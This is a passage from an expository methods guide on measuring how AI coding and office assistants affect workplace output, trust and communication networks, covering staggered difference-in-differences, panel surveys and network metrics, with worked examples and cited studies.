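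Randomizing the adoption dates doesn't fix this. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that the standard estimator is then unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects, but that may not be the average anyone wants. If teams A and B react to the assistant in the same way, the regression returns 0 whichever adopts it first.

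### Comparing only with those still waiting

Both main remedies keep teams that already have the assistant out of the comparison group. They need a team that still doesn't have it in period 3, so suppose team C never adopts it and asks 20 questions in every period.

Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. They take the group's change since its last period without the assistant and subtract the change over the same periods among teams that don't yet have it, or never get it:

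- Team A in period 2: (18 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −2
- Team A in period 3: (14 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −6
- Team B in period 3: (18 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −2

The researcher then chooses how to average these estimates. An overall average gives −3.3. Averaging by length of exposure gives −2 for the first period with the assistant and −6 for the second, which shows the growth. Only team A has reached its second period, however, and in a real study it would be important to check that the growth appears within the same teams, since a team that reacts strongly could have started first. The standard regression on all three teams gives −2. Adding the third team removes the negative weight, but team A's −6 now gets a weight of zero, so the estimate still doesn't reflect the growth.

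Borusyak and colleagues reach the same result by a method called imputation. They estimate each team's usual level and each period's common change from only the observations of teams working without the assistant. They use these estimates to predict what each team with the assistant would have done without it (20 in each case here), then subtract each prediction from the team's actual outcome and average the differences.

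In practice the methods differ mostly in their baseline. Callaway and Sant'Anna measure change from the last period before adoption, whereas imputation uses all the earlier periods. Suppose a team asks 22, 20 and 18 questions in three successive periods and adopts the assistant in the third, while the comparison teams stay at 20. The first method gives 18 − 20 = −2. Imputation gives 18 − 21 = −3, because the team averaged 21 questions over the first two periods. Averaging over more periods gives a steadier baseline if the 22 came from a busy week. But if the team was already asking two fewer questions each period, the true effect is zero and imputation is further off. Roth and colleagues report that in their experience such estimators usually give similar estimates.

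### A company that asked for twice the output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) faced these choices in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The researchers obtained records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They measured how much each person produced, but a study of how colleagues talk or decide would run into the same problems in a rollout like this.

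The researchers used logs from the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code to identify who used them each month. After dropping people with fewer than three active months, they had 451 developers who used an assistant at some point and 113 with no logged use. Early adopters had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues before they adopted. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output, and used colleagues only to estimate changes over time that were common to all developers.

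| Method | Estimate in log points | Approximate gain | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with one common shift, after the company set its target | +0.354 | 42% | Yes |
| Regression with a separate common effect for every month | +0.201 | 22% | Yes |
| Borusyak and colleagues' imputation | +0.132 | 14% | No (p below 0.10) |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +0.162 | 18% | No |

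(An estimate of $b$ log points multiplies output by $e^b$, so +0.354 means 1.42 times as much.)

The estimate falls from +0.354 to +0.201 because the second regression removes all growth that everybody shared. The first allows for only one company-wide change, so its estimate of the effect of adoption includes any later shared growth. The estimate falls further with the two methods whose comparison group excludes developers who have already adopted. This further fall is more surprising, because excluding them made the estimate larger in the three-team example.

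He and colleagues think that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. Nearly everyone at the company had adopted AI by early 2026, so the baseline for each month came from a small group of holdouts. The holdouts' output rose steeply too. The stricter methods assume everyone's output would have risen that much anyway, and subtract the rise. If AI caused part of the rise, they subtract part of AI's effect.

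Some evidence supports this. About a third of the supposed non-users (36 of 113) had written at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-authored. When adoption was dated using those labels as well as the logs, the first estimate rose from +0.354 to +0.410. But the holdouts were under pressure from the target, which could have raised their output without AI. In that case, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth.

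How the researchers coded use may also have contributed. In the two regressions, a developer counts as a user only in months with logged use. A developer on leave for three weeks writes few pull requests and may never open the assistant that month, which makes the months with use look more productive. The stricter methods treat adoption as permanent, so they don't compare months with and without use after a developer adopts the assistant.

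The +0.162 estimate is not significant mostly because it is imprecise. With a p-value above 0.10, its 95% confidence interval runs at least from about −0.03 to +0.35, which includes zero and almost all of the other estimates. All four estimates are positive, and the imputation estimates show significant gains one and three months after adoption. The assistants probably raised output, but the size of the average gain is uncertain by a factor of nearly three.

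### Ten months to reach the target

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month, so a six-month study that began when the company set the target would have ended before the company reached it.

This delay could arise even if the effect on each individual is immediate. Suppose a tenth of a firm's staff adopt each month for ten months, and each person's output jumps by 40% on the first day and then stays level. The firm's average output rises by four percentage points a month, even though the effect on each person never grows. He and colleagues make the same point with simulated data, where the individual jumps look like a gradual rise when developers are lined up by the date of the target.

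The real data show little steady growth when developers are aligned by their own adoption dates. With monthly calendar effects, output was 1.32 times its pre-adoption level after three months of use, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine. Imputation gives smaller gains that follow the same pattern. For the average developer, this looks more like a one-time increase than a slow effect.

The estimated gain in output grows with accumulated use. The researchers added each developer's total AI-written lines through the previous month to the regression. With monthly calendar effects included, starting to use an assistant raises output by about 12%, and the combined gain from adoption and accumulated use reaches 46% at the level of use in April 2026. A linear term for months since adoption did not predict output.

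Developers choose how much they use the assistant, but not how many months have passed since they adopted it. Productive developers produce more lines of every kind, including AI-written ones, so high output may partly cause high accumulated use. For this reason, He and colleagues treat the growth with accumulated use as an association and trust its direction more than its size.

The estimate also depends on how the model scales accumulated lines. It uses their logarithm, with a coefficient of about 0.025, so the first 1,000 lines add about 0.17 log points and the next 9,000 add only 0.06. Most of the gain from accumulated use could therefore come early, which would fit the nearly flat event study. A square-root version, which gives later lines more weight, fits the data slightly better and puts the combined gain at 59%.

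### New models in the middle of the study

Anthropic released three new models during the study: Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Developers might have gained because they had learned to use the tools or because the tools had improved.

Everyone at the company could use each new model from the same date, so the monthly calendar effects absorbed any gain that all developers shared. He and colleagues could test only whether developers who were using an assistant gained more after each release than developers who weren't. The differences were +0.16 log points after Sonnet 4.5, −0.01 after Opus 4.5 and −0.25 after Opus 4.6, and none was statistically significant. As a check, they tested a made-up release in August 2025 and got +0.09.

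These results provide very little evidence about whether the models mattered. After the last release, only 36 developers had at least one month without recorded use, so there was hardly anyone to compare users with. The logs also didn't record which model people used. He and colleagues doubt that such records would have solved the problem, because people took up each new model gradually while their total use was also rising.

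Comparing newcomers with experienced users on the same date holds the model constant, but early adopters may differ from newcomers in other ways. A firm could separate the effect of a new model from the effect of exposure by randomly choosing some teams to switch to it later than others, for example by three months. If questions to colleagues then dropped only in the teams with the new model, the upgrade would be the cause, since average exposure would be the same in both groups.

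### When nobody is left to compare with

If the study had only teams A and B, it would have no comparison group in period 3, when both have the assistant. Team A's questions have fallen by 6 by then, but the study couldn't tell how much of that drop would have happened anyway. Borusyak and colleagues prove that if everyone eventually adopts, a study can measure the effect only for as long as the gap between the first and last adoption dates, unless it makes further assumptions about the effects. Without such assumptions, measuring the assistant's effect in a team's twelfth month requires another team that starts at least twelve months after the first.

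A regression may still produce an estimate for the later months by assuming that the assistant has the same effect on every team in the team's first period of use. Team A's first-period effect, estimated from period 2, is −2, so the regression assumes −2 for team B as well. By period 3, A's questions have fallen by 4 more than B's, which puts A's effect at −6. That is correct here, but if B had started with a better model and lost 5 questions in its first period, the difference would be only 1, and the same calculation would give −3 for team A, half the true effect. Model upgrades make this kind of error likely because late adopters start with a different product.

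For a firm, the spacing between teams' start dates therefore matters more than the length of the record. If all the teams started within six weeks, two years of data can support a clean estimate for only the first six weeks. Having a few teams wait longer helps, but those teams may be unusual by the end. The developers who avoided AI at an enthusiastic company with unlimited budgets probably were.

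### Usage logs under a target

Targets can distort the measurements. The software company's target applied to output, which could have led developers to split their work into smaller pull requests. He et al. found instead that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. A target for use of the assistant can inflate the measure of exposure.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an internal assistant to its non-production staff in March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

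By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once, but many were clearly aiming for the required 200 queries a month. Among people who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use surged in the last days before the monthly deadline. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work. These figures are descriptive, because the requirement began everywhere at once and left no comparison group for estimating what use would have been without it.

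The next change provided a comparison group. In July, headquarters lowered the target from 200 to 100, but it announced this in an informal memo, and some branches waited for clearer instructions. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept the old target all year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare branches that switched with branches still at 200 through the end of the year.

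Switching reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Useful queries fell by about three, which was not statistically significant. The drop was immediate and lasting, so the standard regression should have little bias here. An estimator that excludes branches that had already switched from the comparison group gave similar results.

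Monthly sales also rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual output was measured. This finding is less certain because it covers only eight branches. Time saved is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Even at five minutes each, 26 pointless queries take a little over two hours a month, or roughly 1% of a full-time job. Gong and colleagues suggest that people may also have shifted toward more useful queries, or that the end-of-month rush to meet the target had interfered with selling.

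When employees must meet a target number of queries, query counts are a poor measure of exposure for a study of slow effects. An employee who submits 200 queries a month for a year looks heavily exposed, but if nearly a third are filler, she has had much less practice at relying on the assistant than her total of 2,400 suggests. If the target later falls, her recorded use drops while her real use hardly changes, and a researcher could mistake the drop for a loss of interest. Query counts that bunch just above the target are a warning sign, and a researcher can look for them even without access to the text of the queries.

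## Repeated surveys and interviews with the same people

Usage logs can show how often an engineer opens the assistant, but not whether she trusts her colleagues' code or feels free to ask them for help. Researchers have to ask her, and ask her again later to learn whether her answers change. A panel study measures the same people or teams repeatedly, in rounds called waves. This lets researchers separate changes within a person from stable differences between people, which a single survey can't do.

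### Differences between people and changes within them

Suppose four engineers answer three surveys, each time reporting how many hours a week they use the assistant and rating how much they trust their colleagues' work from 1 to 7.

| Engineer | Weekly hours of use, waves 1 to 3 | Trust, waves 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Ben | 4, 3, 2 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Carla | 10, 11, 12 | 4, 4, 4 |
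| Dev | 12, 11, 10 | 4, 4, 4 |

In every wave, the heavy users report two points less trust than the light users. But Carla's use rose by two hours, Dev's fell by two, and neither changed their trust rating. The difference may have existed before the assistant arrived, since people who doubt their colleagues' answers have more reason to ask the assistant. A manager who saw only one wave would miss that the ratings stayed the same, and might conclude that the assistant erodes trust.

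A simple within-person model estimates the two patterns separately:

$$T_{it} = c_t + b\,\bar U_i + w\,(U_{it} - \bar U_i) + a_i + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $T_{it}$ is person $i$'s trust in wave $t$, $U_{it}$ is her use in that wave and $\bar U_i$ is her average use over all waves. The coefficient $b$ measures how trust differs between people who use the assistant more and people who use it less, while $w$ measures how a person's trust differs when she uses it more or less than usual. The term $c_t$ captures anything that shifts everyone's trust in one wave, $a_i$ is the part of a person's stable trust level that her average use does not explain, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. For the four engineers, $b$ is −0.25 points of trust per weekly hour and $w$ is zero.

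A $w$ of zero doesn't rule out a slow effect. If an engineer uses the assistant for ten hours every week of the study and her trust falls by half a point a year, she contributes nothing to $w$, because her use never departs from its average. To look for a slow effect, a researcher can replace current use with total use so far. But total use only rises, so the estimate depends on comparing people who accumulate it at different speeds, and those people may differ in other ways.

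### Three studies of people at work

Two studies followed the same people at work, and a third tried to.

| | First wave | Second wave | People in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews at a software organization | 15 (February–March 2023) | 10 (February–March 2025) | 10 |
| Survey of software engineers | 158 (October 2024) | 101 (April 2025) | 95 |
| Survey of Copilot users | 106 (November–December 2024) | 90 (March–April 2025) | Few |

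*AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with members of an organization that assembles remote teams for short software projects. In 2023, members hoped AI would detect when a colleague had stopped contributing or a team had gone quiet. Two years later, they used AI mostly for their own coding and writing, and those problems remained. But their expectations of each other had changed. One engineer said that a feature that used to take a day now took four hours, and that managers and teammates had come to expect that speed. People also expected colleagues to be open about using AI and able to explain whatever they delivered.

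*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed engineers in 28 countries who already used these tools. The engineers rated how AI had changed the time they spent on six tasks, from much less to much more. Over six months, the balance of these ratings shifted from creating code toward checking it by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, although no single task changed significantly. In the second wave, some engineers commented on their colleagues. One had much less trust that heavy AI users knew what their own code was doing, and another had seen juniors pursue the wrong solution much further when nobody supervised them. Such views are worth measuring, but these comments don't show how common they are or whether they are spreading.

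The Copilot survey covered contact more directly, but only how useful the tool was for it. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026) studied administrators and scientists at a large German research organization. Administrators found Copilot useful for getting feedback, while scientists' ratings of its usefulness for feedback fell between the waves. Ratings for networking were neutral to slightly negative. An administrator who gets useful feedback from Copilot may ask her colleagues for less feedback or bring them a better draft, and the survey could not distinguish between the two. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture longer-term effects on collaboration.

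None of the three studies followed whole teams. Even the ten people whom Xiao and colleagues interviewed twice came from several project teams, in an organization where teams last only as long as their projects. The interviews can show how these people's experience of teamwork changed, but not how any particular team changed. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so the new expectations may have come partly from other pressures on the organization.

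### Who answers the second time

Dropout biases a panel study when the people who leave would have given different answers from those who stay. In the Copilot survey, scientists' average rating of the tool's usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09 on a scale from −3 to +3. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that people learned to use it better, but so few people answered both times that the researchers had to treat the waves as two separate samples. The rise could therefore also reflect a change in who answered.

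The average could have risen without any learning if the least satisfied scientists had dropped out. The first wave had 66 scientists and the second had 51, so an extreme case would be that the second group was the first without its 15 least satisfied members. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, those 15 would have averaged about −1.7, and removing them would raise the average from 0.42 to about 1.04, which is nearly the whole increase. In fact, most of the second group were different people.

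Of the engineers in the first sample, 60% stayed in the survey. Vella and Blincoe compared those who stayed with those who left on six characteristics, including experience, role and country, and found no significant differences. In the published first-wave averages, the whole sample rated AI's effect on their ability to concentrate at 3.57 out of 5, and those who stayed rated it at 3.54, so those who left did not start out less happy with AI. Vella and Blincoe worry that they may have become less happy with it afterwards, which first-wave answers cannot rule out.

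Researchers can give more weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. This works only if the first wave recorded whatever made people leave. Researchers can also calculate the lowest and highest results that the missing answers would allow. These bounds require no such assumption, but they are often very wide. In both waves, 84% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. If that held for the 95 who stayed, about 80 of them said this. The share among all 158 could then be from 51%, if none of the 63 who left would have agreed, to 91%, if all of them would have.

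A better remedy is to reach some of the people who dropped out, even with a single question by phone, and to keep surveying people who stop using the assistant. Vella and Blincoe excluded anyone who was not currently using one, so their results describe continuing users. In a small study, who leaves can matter more than how many. Xiao and colleagues lost five of their 15 participants, including both project managers. The managers had supplied much of the 2023 material on communication problems, and one described the job as being about people. The finding that these problems persisted therefore lacks follow-up evidence from the two people who had worked on them most closely.

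### When a rating changes its meaning

Suppose an engineer rates her colleagues' help at 5 out of 7 in January and 3 in December. Her colleagues may have become less helpful. Or they may answer as quickly as before, but she now expects faster answers because she uses an assistant that replies in seconds. In the second case, the assistant has changed her standards but not her colleagues' behavior.

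One remedy is to ask her in December to rate January again. If she now gives January a 3 as well, her standard has changed rather than the help. This relies on her memory of January, which may have become less accurate over the year. Asking for counts, such as how many colleagues she approached last week, makes her answers depend less on her standard. When a survey has several questions on one topic, researchers can also test whether the answers still relate to each other in the same way.

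A survey question can have a comparison built into its wording. Vella and Blincoe asked how productivity had changed "since using an AI coding assistant", so each rating is relative to productivity before the assistant. An engineer who answers "somewhat better" both times is reporting that a gain has lasted, and a steady 84% is consistent with a gain that appeared before the first wave and then stopped growing.

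The 2023 interview questions covered AI in general, and people imagined systems that could coordinate projects and sense tension in a team. By 2025, they were instead describing ChatGPT and coding assistants they used every day. Xiao and colleagues reminded each person of their earlier statements before asking for a comparison. This makes it harder for people to forget or revise their old hopes, but it may also encourage them to tell a story of disappointment. The interviews are good evidence that the 2023 hopes went unmet, but weaker evidence on whether communication got better or worse, since the first round mostly recorded what people imagined AI would do.

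### Too few waves, or waves at the wrong time

Two waves show only the difference between two dates. If the hypothetical team asks each other fewer questions in December than in June, the decline may have ended in July or may still be under way. A third wave helps to distinguish these two cases.

The first wave of surveys or interviews should take place before people start using the assistant. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, the organization gave out licenses in May 2024, but the first wave they analyzed began that November, so the baseline already included any change from the first six months. Vella and Blincoe did not record how long each engineer had been using AI, so it is impossible to compare engineers after the same length of use. The tools also changed during both studies. Microsoft updated Copilot eight times between the start of Schmidt and colleagues' first wave and the end of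 their second, and 82% of the engineers who answered Vella and Blincoe's survey twice had switched to a different combination of tools.

Answering survey questions can change people, which is a problem when waves are frequent. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days and filled in a survey after each session. The chatbot used personal information about some participants but not others. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. But all participants used a chatbot and answered the survey five times, so the design cannot separate the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of repeated surveys. Researchers can check whether the surveys had an effect by adding new respondents at each wave and comparing them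 with people who have answered before and have had similar exposure to AI assistants.

For a workplace study of slow effects, a sensible schedule might be one round of surveys and interviews before the rollout, monthly rounds for the first three months, then quarterly rounds for a year or more. The early rounds would detect a novelty effect, and the later ones would show whether the group's communication and decisions are still changing.

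More waves also help with noise, which affects measurements of change more than measurements of level. Vella and Blincoe's data show a pattern somewhat like that of the four engineers. In the first wave, people who said AI improved their concentration also tended to report higher productivity (a correlation of 0.49). But changes in one rating between the waves were not significantly associated with changes in the other.

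This might mean that the link exists only between people. It might also mean that the survey could not pick up the changes, since 77% of respondents gave the same productivity rating both times, leaving only about 22 people whose rating moved at all. If ratings vary equally in both waves and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of a change is

$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in one wave that reflects real differences and $r$ is the correlation between the waves. With $\rho$ at 0.7 and $r$ at 0.5, only 40% of the variation in changes is real. A true correlation of 0.5 between two such changes would then look like 0.2, which is barely detectable with 94 people. Vella and Blincoe used a single question for each topic to keep the survey short. Averaging several questions would have raised $\rho$.

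### Does use come before distrust?

With repeated measurements, it is tempting to ask which came first. A cross-lagged model predicts each measure in the next wave from both measures in this one:

$$T_{i,t+1} = p\,T_{it} + q\,U_{it} + e_{i,t+1}, \qquad U_{i,t+1} = m\,U_{it} + n\,T_{it} + f_{i,t+1}.$$

The coefficient $q$ shows whether heavier use of the assistant now predicts lower trust later, among people who report the same trust now. The coefficient $n$ shows whether lower trust now predicts heavier use later. Both can be true at once. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant, whose use may contribute to the isolation, result from it, or both.

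Stable differences between people can produce a false result. Suppose light users have a stable trust level of 6 and heavy users one of 4, and each rating lands one point above or below that level by chance. Among people who answer 5 in the first wave, the light users have rated one point below their stable level and the heavy users one point above. In the second wave, these light users average 6 and these heavy users average 4. The heavy users now report less trust than light users who gave the same first answer, so $q$ is negative even though the assistant affected nobody.

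A newer version of the model estimates a stable level for each person and tests only deviations from that level. It needs at least three waves of data, so none of the workplace studies above could have used it in full.

Even this version does not establish cause, since one thing can follow another without being caused by it, as Li and colleagues note. A move to an unfamiliar project, which can also mislead an event study, could raise an engineer's use first and lower her trust months later. Surveys six months apart may also miss an effect of use on trust that appears within days, or come too early to catch one that takes a year.

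### Use that people choose

A four-week experiment shows that results can differ between what researchers assign and what participants choose. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a text or voice chatbot for personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

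The updated results, from October 2025, show no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. These results supersede the claim in MIT Media Lab's summary of the project that one condition, non-personal conversations, tended to increase emotional dependence. The summary describes the link between longer use and worse outcomes as correlational, not causal.

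Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this does not establish whether chatbot use made people lonelier or loneliness led them to use the chatbot more. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier than her first answers would predict. Participants also used the chatbot little, averaging just over five minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in four weeks. This makes a large effect on their social lives less likely. It also means the study provides little evidence about a tool that people use all day at work.

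The null result for the assigned conditions does not show that chatbots are harmless either, because every group had one and the random assignment only compared different kinds. A trial can test the effect of having a chatbot at all by including a group without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. A sample of that size can detect effects less than a third as large as a sample of 981 can, so it could reveal a small effect that smaller trials miss.

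The same gap between access and use arises at work. Alibaba's trial assigned the assistant at random, but its agents chose when and how to use it, so *Generative AI in Action* could not identify the best level of use. To study the effect of using the assistant more, researchers could randomly encourage some teams to do so, for example with extra training, and follow all the teams for a year. Dividing the difference in trust between the encouraged teams and the others by the difference in use, as in the Copilot experiment, would estimate the effect of the extra use. This estimate would be valid only if the training did not also change trust directly, for example by bringing teammates together.

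## Communication networks built from email, chat and meeting records

An engineer asked how many colleagues she dealt with last month will mostly be guessing, but her firm's email, chat and calendar systems logged every message and scheduled meeting, including those from before anyone planned a study. To build a network from these logs, researchers have to decide which events count as a relationship, or tie, between people. Those decisions can change the size, timing and even the sign of an effect.

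### From events to ties

An announcement to 200 people creates few real connections, so a researcher might ignore messages with many recipients, or count two people as connected only if one replies to the other. Large meetings raise a similar problem because a meeting of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. One meeting of twelve adds 66 pairs, more than the 60 from ten meetings of four. Dividing a meeting's length by the number of other people in it reduces this distortion. An hour with three others then counts as 20 minutes with each, and an hour with eleven others as about five. Combining channels also helps. Dillon et al. identified each worker's close colleagues from email, meetings and joint writing.

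The period over which a researcher counts contacts, called the window, affects when a change seems to happen. Suppose an engineer is in touch with the same 12 colleagues every month, gets an AI assistant on January 1, and stops contacting four of them that day. A one-month count falls to 8 in January. A three-month count stays at 12 in January and February, because it still includes December, and falls to 8 only in March. The longer window makes an immediate drop look like a delayed effect. With a very short window, however, a colleague she talks to every six weeks will seem to come and go.

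Researchers can weight the tie between two people by the number of messages they exchange or the time they spend communicating, and an assistant may change one without the other. For example, Microsoft's office assistant cut the time workers spent on email but not the number of conversations they replied to. A network weighted by replies would hardly change, but weighting by hours would make ties look weaker even though no one had stopped writing to a colleague.

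### Broader and more concentrated at once

The simplest measure of a person's network is her number of contacts. Clustering is the share of possible links among those contacts that actually exist:

$$C = \frac{\text{links among her contacts}}{k(k-1)/2},$$

where $k$ is the number of contacts. Concentration on strong ties is the share of her contact time that goes to the few people she deals with most. Suppose an engineer has four contacts before the assistant arrives and later gains two more, who know neither each other nor the original four.

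| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | 4 | 6 |
| Links among them, out of those possible | 3 of 6 | 3 of 15 |
| Clustering | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weekly hours with each contact | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6, 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Share of hours with the top two | 70% | 83% |

Her network has become both broader and more concentrated, so a study could reach opposite conclusions about the assistant's effect depending on whether it reported only her number of contacts or only her top two contacts' share of her communication. Clustering fell because the two new contacts added nine possible links, none of which exist, and not because any of her original contacts stopped talking to each other.

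The result also depends on the cutoff for a tie. If any contact counts as a tie, she goes from four ties to six. If a tie requires half an hour a week, she has four both times, and if it requires an hour, she drops from four to three. Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by calculating an effective number of contacts, $1/\sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of her time spent with contact $i$. This measure gives little weight to people she barely sees, and it falls from 3.3 to 2.7.

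Centrality describes how important a person's position is in the whole network. Degree centrality, which the European firm's trial used, counts a person's connections. Betweenness centrality reflects how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. If the newcomers have no other route to her colleagues, nine pairs of people now depend on her to reach each other. That makes her a possible go-between, but as *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) notes, a member's position does not establish what that member provides or obtains. The review also describes deacons who had higher betweenness in an information network but not significantly more contacts, which shows that the two measures can differ.

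### Why ties can change slowly

A network can keep changing long after people's behavior has settled. Suppose an engineer gains $f$ new contacts a month and loses a fraction $d$ of her existing ones:

$$N_{t+1} = (1-d)\,N_t + f.$$

Someone who each month gains two contacts and loses 10% of her existing ones stays at 20 contacts. An AI assistant then starts answering some of the questions that used to lead her to new people, and she immediately drops to 1.5 new contacts a month. Her network shrinks gradually, by a total of 0.5 contacts after one month, 2.3 after six and 3.6 after twelve, and eventually settles at 15.

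She would also end up at 15 if she kept meeting two people a month but lost 13.3% of her contacts each month instead of 10%. The count alone doesn't distinguish these cases very well. A manager could arrange introductions if people are meeting fewer new contacts, but people who are losing more contacts need reasons to stay in touch. Researchers can use the records to count new and lost ties separately. New ties show up at once, but a lost tie looks like a pause until enough silent weeks have passed, so the last months of any dataset will understate losses.

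This model treats every tie as independent, but people often meet through someone they both know. *Engineering Social Networks* (2026), a study of first-year university students, therefore models triangles as well as links. The university randomly assigned students to groups, so differences in contact between groupmates and other students don't simply reflect who chose whom. Small groups with a social purpose were effective at shaping friendship networks. Estimates for classrooms were noisier and showed no significant effect on triangle formation. Why people are brought together may therefore matter more than being in the same room, which is relevant to rollouts that begin with joint training sessions. The study's model still leaves out any dependence beyond links and triangles, such as a whole department losing touch after its only organizer leaves.

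### Heavy users of Copilot

In a Microsoft Research study of activity traces from Microsoft 365, AI adoption was associated with a 7.1% rise in communication actions among heavy users and a 21.2% rise in their actions in productivity applications. The study used difference in differences and defined heavy users as those with more than 100 uses over 20 weeks, according to Collab365 Spaces' summary, *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions*.

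More than 100 uses in 20 weeks is a little over one per working day, so these people were not extreme users. But nobody can know who will pass the threshold until the 20 weeks are over, and by then whatever made people busy has affected both how much they used the assistant and how many messages they sent.

Suppose a firm gives Copilot to half its staff and Copilot has no effect on communication. Over the next 20 weeks, half of the people in each group work on busy projects and send 7% more messages, while the other half have less work and send 7% fewer. Among the people with Copilot, the busy ones use it more than 100 times and the others don't. A researcher who compares these heavy users with everyone who has no license will find a 7% rise that Copilot did not cause. Subtracting each person's earlier level does not remove this difference, because the heavy users and the comparison group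 may have started at the same level.

Heavy users may also differ from other people before they start using an assistant. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, licensed workers who had attended more video meetings beforehand later used Copilot more. The number of email conversations they had replied to and the number of people they had written to did not predict use. Difference in differences removes a stable gap in meetings between heavy users and others, but people with many meetings may also have more volatile workloads or work in growing departments.

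A better analysis would use only information available before the rollout. Researchers could use earlier behavior to predict how much each person would use the tool, whether or not they had a license, and then compare the likely heavy users with and without licenses. This would still require licenses to have been assigned nearly at random. Without such a step, the 7.1% is evidence that heavy use and more communication are correlated, but weak evidence of what would happen if a firm pushed its light users to use the tool more.

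### Fewer collaborators, longer discussions

Two studies of GitHub, a platform where programmers share and discuss code, seem to conflict on whether a coding assistant brings people together. The assistant in both is GitHub Copilot, which is a different product from the office assistant.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) studied 187,489 developers, using a cutoff in eligibility for free access to Copilot. Developers just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a jump in behavior there is probably due to the assistant. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that access led developers to move time from project management to coding, and that their number of collaborators fell by 79.3%. The shift toward coding was larger among less able programmers, who also worked more on their own and explored more.

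This design gives the strongest evidence in the section that an assistant can reduce contact, at least for developers near the cutoff. It gives little evidence about the most prominent developers or about beginners. The number of collaborators lost in a 79% fall also depends on the starting level. A developer who worked mostly on solo projects and averaged half a collaborator per period would drop to about 0.1, a loss of about 0.4 collaborators.

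Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied projects instead of individual developers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that, across the study's 4.9 million monthly observations, code contributions rose 5.9% and coordination time rose 8% after projects adopted Copilot. Discussions became longer, and more people took part in each decision. Core developers, who knew the project well, gained more from the tool than peripheral developers, who caused more of the coordination.

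Both results can be true. Imagine a project in which the maintainer and three other people discuss every proposed change. After Copilot arrives, the maintainer joins only half the discussions, while a newcomer joins all of them. The average discussion grows from 4 people to 4.5, so a study of projects would find more contact even though a study of maintainers would find less. The effect on the code depends on whether the newcomer can spot the mistakes that the maintainer would have caught.

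### How far the designs explain the signs

Together with the two workplace trials, these studies give every possible sign.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Workers offered a license and others at the same firm | Hours in meetings | None detected |
| European technology firm | Staff with and without a customized assistant | Connections per person | Up |
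| Microsoft Research, in Collab365 Spaces | Heavy users before and after adoption, against a comparison group | Communication actions | Up 7.1% |
| Song and colleagues | Open-source projects with and without Copilot | Coordination time | Up 8% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Developers on either side of an eligibility cutoff | Collaborators per developer | Down 79.3% |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes. With the reported gains, a heavy user who performed 500 actions a week in productivity applications and 500 in communication tools would perform 606 and about 536. She would communicate more, but communication would fall from 50% of her activity to 47%. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding on time concerns a shift from one kind of work to another, which can happen even when a person sends more messages in total. The fall they found in the number of collaborators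 is harder to reconcile with the other results, because it is a count of people rather than a share of activity.

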